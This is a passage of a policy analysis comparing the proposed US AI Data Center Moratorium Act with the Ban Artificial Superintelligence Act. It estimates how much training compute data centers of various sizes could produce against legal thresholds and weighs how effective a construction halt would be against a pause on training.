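The bill's prospects have improved since March, when PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats won both chambers in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a national moratorium. But many Democrats have not endorsed the bill, and President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data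 centers, could veto it.

### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September Sanders introduced a second bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, that would stop the training of advanced AI directly. It would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability in most tasks or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules.

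| | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Activity paused | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Developing advanced AI systems |
| Threshold | AI work "at scale", or 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | 10²⁵ operations of training compute |
| Existing data centers | Can train any model | Cannot develop models above the threshold |
| End of the pause | New laws, including one that ends it expressly | A working department with safety rules |
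| Other countries | Export ban | International agreements and export controls |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |

The superintelligence bill would also require companies to submit plans to the department before developing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The data center bill lacks this requirement and would end its halt once the government reviewed products before release.

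The bill's sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar commitments. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

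The bill may cover much more than its title suggests. It bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models can automate research. If they are right, the bill could make it illegal for companies to keep models they already sell. Congress could fix this by redrafting the bill, and Casar has proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, but a dangerous ability is much harder to define than a 20 MW building.

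### Why regulators look at compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the main academic argument for controlling AI through its hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide. A government can count chips and restrict who gets them, which is harder to do with an algorithm because anyone who has it can copy it.

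The supply is also very concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. A government that controlled sales by a few of these companies could affect developers everywhere. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy, and concentrate power.

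This argument supports controls on chips more directly than controls on buildings. A data center is easy to see, but a developer can rent another one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips. Under this agreement, a new data center could open as long as nobody used it for a prohibited run.

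When Sanders's office announced the construction bill, it cited more than 100 local data center moratoria, and 12 states considering their own, as a sign of political support. It did not claim that the moratoria had slowed AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the same office, compares the superintelligence bill's proposed prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties are a closer precedent for the bill's aim than data center moratoria are, though a model's weights are much easier to copy than enriched uranium.

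### From megawatts to training compute

Construction limits are set in megawatts, while laws on advanced AI usually count training operations. Dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run in seconds gives the number of training operations.

Consider a 50 MW site full of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. With cooling and other losses of about 10%, each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site holds about 35,000. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers typically achieve about 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

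35,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Meta's experience suggests that these inputs are realistic. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, which ran at 38–43% of their peak speed, and the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The 50 MW site could repeat that run in about a month. Cooling affects the result more than any other property of the building. If the site had a power usage effectiveness of 1.56, the average for data centers, it would hold about 25,000 chips and perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

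Newer chips do more with the same power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which data centers began installing in large numbers in 2025, each need about 2.1 kilowatts and perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The site would hold only about 24,000 of them but could perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 70% more than with H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne's campus in Johor implies nearly the same computing per megawatt. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, should raise the total again.

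The table applies the same assumptions to other sites.

| Site | 90 days with H100s | 90 days with Blackwell chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ with Blackwell | Time to reach 10²⁶ with Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kW, Plattsburgh's proposed limit | 6.5 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| Just under 20 MW | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | 12 days | 4 months |
| Just under 50 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 5 days | 7 weeks |
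| Four linked sites just under 50 MW each | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 × 10²⁶ | 29 hours | 12 days |
| An existing 1,000 MW site | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 6 hours | 2.4 days |

#### Compared with legal thresholds

The superintelligence bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. So does Hawley's earlier evaluation bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), according to Congress Docket. The other three measures regulate large models without pausing all work on them.

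A 50 MW construction limit is very loose by these standards. A site just below it could exceed the superintelligence bill's threshold in five days, and one just below 20 MW could do so in less than two weeks. Plattsburgh's 300-kilowatt limit comes closest to preventing a large training run, though that was not its purpose.

A 19 MW site built to train AI models would escape the construction bill's 20 MW equipment test, but the bill would probably still cover it as AI work "at scale". The developer's best argument in court would be that "at scale" means something larger.

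Linking several sites is a more serious problem for limits based only on megawatts. For example, four 49 MW sites in different towns would apparently escape New York's order. The table's figures include no delays for communication between the sites. If such delays wasted 20% of their capacity, the four sites could still perform about 5.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

The construction bill combines sites under common control that are "otherwise connected". A regulator could argue that a fiber-optic cable connects two distant sites, but the surrounding words, "contiguous" and "adjacent", suggest that Congress would mean physical proximity. The separate test for AI work "at scale" might still cover each site individually.

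### What existing data centers could still do

Limits on construction cannot prevent existing sites from training larger models. A 1,000 MW site with Blackwell chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, 150 times California's threshold. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training.

Better methods would increase what the same hardware can do. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, reaching the same performance at the end of a two-year freeze would take an eighth as much compute as at the start. With the paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving, the compute needed would fall by a factor of between 3 and 28.

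The freeze would still remove a major source of progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had been growing by four to five times a year. Growth of 4.5 times a year, combined with an eight-month halving time, gives an improvement of nearly 13 times a year. With hardware frozen, better methods alone would give about 2.8 times a year. On this rough calculation, a year of progress at the earlier rate would take about two and a half years.

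That may underestimate the delay, because researchers need computing to test new methods. It may also overestimate the delay, because developers do not yet use all their chips for training, and AI increasingly helps with the research. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

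The construction bill therefore needs its ban on upgrades to limit AI development. Without it, an operator could replace H100s with Blackwell chips and get 70% more training compute from the same building and power supply. The precedents offer little guidance on such a ban, because most of them let operators install faster machines.

### Buildings and training runs

Stopping construction is a crude way to stop training. The bill would block a new cloud data center for hospitals if it had dense racks and drew more than 20 MW, while an existing data center could still be used to train the world's largest model. The superintelligence bill's pause avoids both problems because it applies to the models themselves.

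Officials would find a training limit harder to enforce than a construction halt. They can see a building site from a satellite, but chips look much the same whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, officials would need records, inspections or technical checks inside the data center. A company could also try to stay below the limit by dividing its work into several runs and combining the results, so the law would have to define when a run begins and ends.

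The two bills could complement each other. A construction halt is easy to check and limits future capacity, while a training limit applies to existing capacity but needs much closer supervision. The construction bill alone would not regulate models already in use or new ones trained on existing chips.

### A shortage that ends and a danger that may not

Most of the earlier halts addressed a problem that engineers or regulators could solve, such as Plattsburgh's electricity bills or Dublin's shortage of power lines. Once they solve it, the reason for the halt disappears. A government that halts AI because nobody can control it would need the halt to last until someone can, and nobody knows how long that would take.

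This difference could split the coalition behind a national moratorium. If Congress made data centers supply their own power and pay for grid upgrades, Hawley and many voters might get most of what they want. Developers would then have a good argument for resuming construction, although AI would be no safer. Building private power plants could even speed up AI development by removing the wait for a grid connection.

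The construction bill tries to prevent this by requiring laws on safety, jobs and electricity before the halt can end. That gives each group a reason to support the others' demands. It also makes the halt very hard to end as planned, since a Congress that agreed on AI safety might still disagree about sharing the industry's wealth. It would be simpler for Congress to repeal the moratorium than to meet all its conditions.

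### How quickly a halt would work

A freeze on new permits acts slowly. In Singapore, data center capacity kept growing for about five years after the freeze began. That delay was acceptable for a government planning its electricity supply, but a freeze that slow would be little use against a danger that could arrive within two or three years.

The construction bill would act sooner because it would stop work in progress. A data center hall due to open next month would stay closed, so the supply of new computing in the United States would fall almost at once. A pause on training would be faster still, because developers could stop a run the same day without losing much work.

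The urgency of the AI race also creates a problem for any domestic law. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. In September Trump repeated that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins", and boasted that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". A lead that large would give the country some time to pause without falling behind, but rivals could use the pause to catch up if the lead is small.

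### The case for a halt and the case against it

The best argument for a construction halt is that governments already know how to stop construction, and outsiders can check that it has stopped. A halt combined with a ban on upgrades and exports would slow the growth of training compute even if Congress never agreed on a definition of superintelligence. Even if the halt did not stop every dangerous model, a delay of a year or two could give regulators time to write rules and safety researchers time to improve their methods.

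The best argument against a construction halt is that it would be expensive and poorly targeted. It would block useful computing while leaving the leading developers with their existing chips, which would become more valuable because new competitors could not build. Companies would have a strong incentive to work on improving algorithms, which governments find much harder to observe than data centers. When the halt ended, developers might install several years' worth of better chips at once, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. Congress could target the danger more directly by limiting training, as the superintelligence bill does.

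Much of this disagreement depends on how much computing a dangerous system would require. If training one took 10²⁹ operations with current methods, a single 1,000 MW site with Blackwell chips would need more than six years, and a construction halt could delay the system considerably. If it took 10²⁸, the same site would need about eight months, and a halt would come too late.
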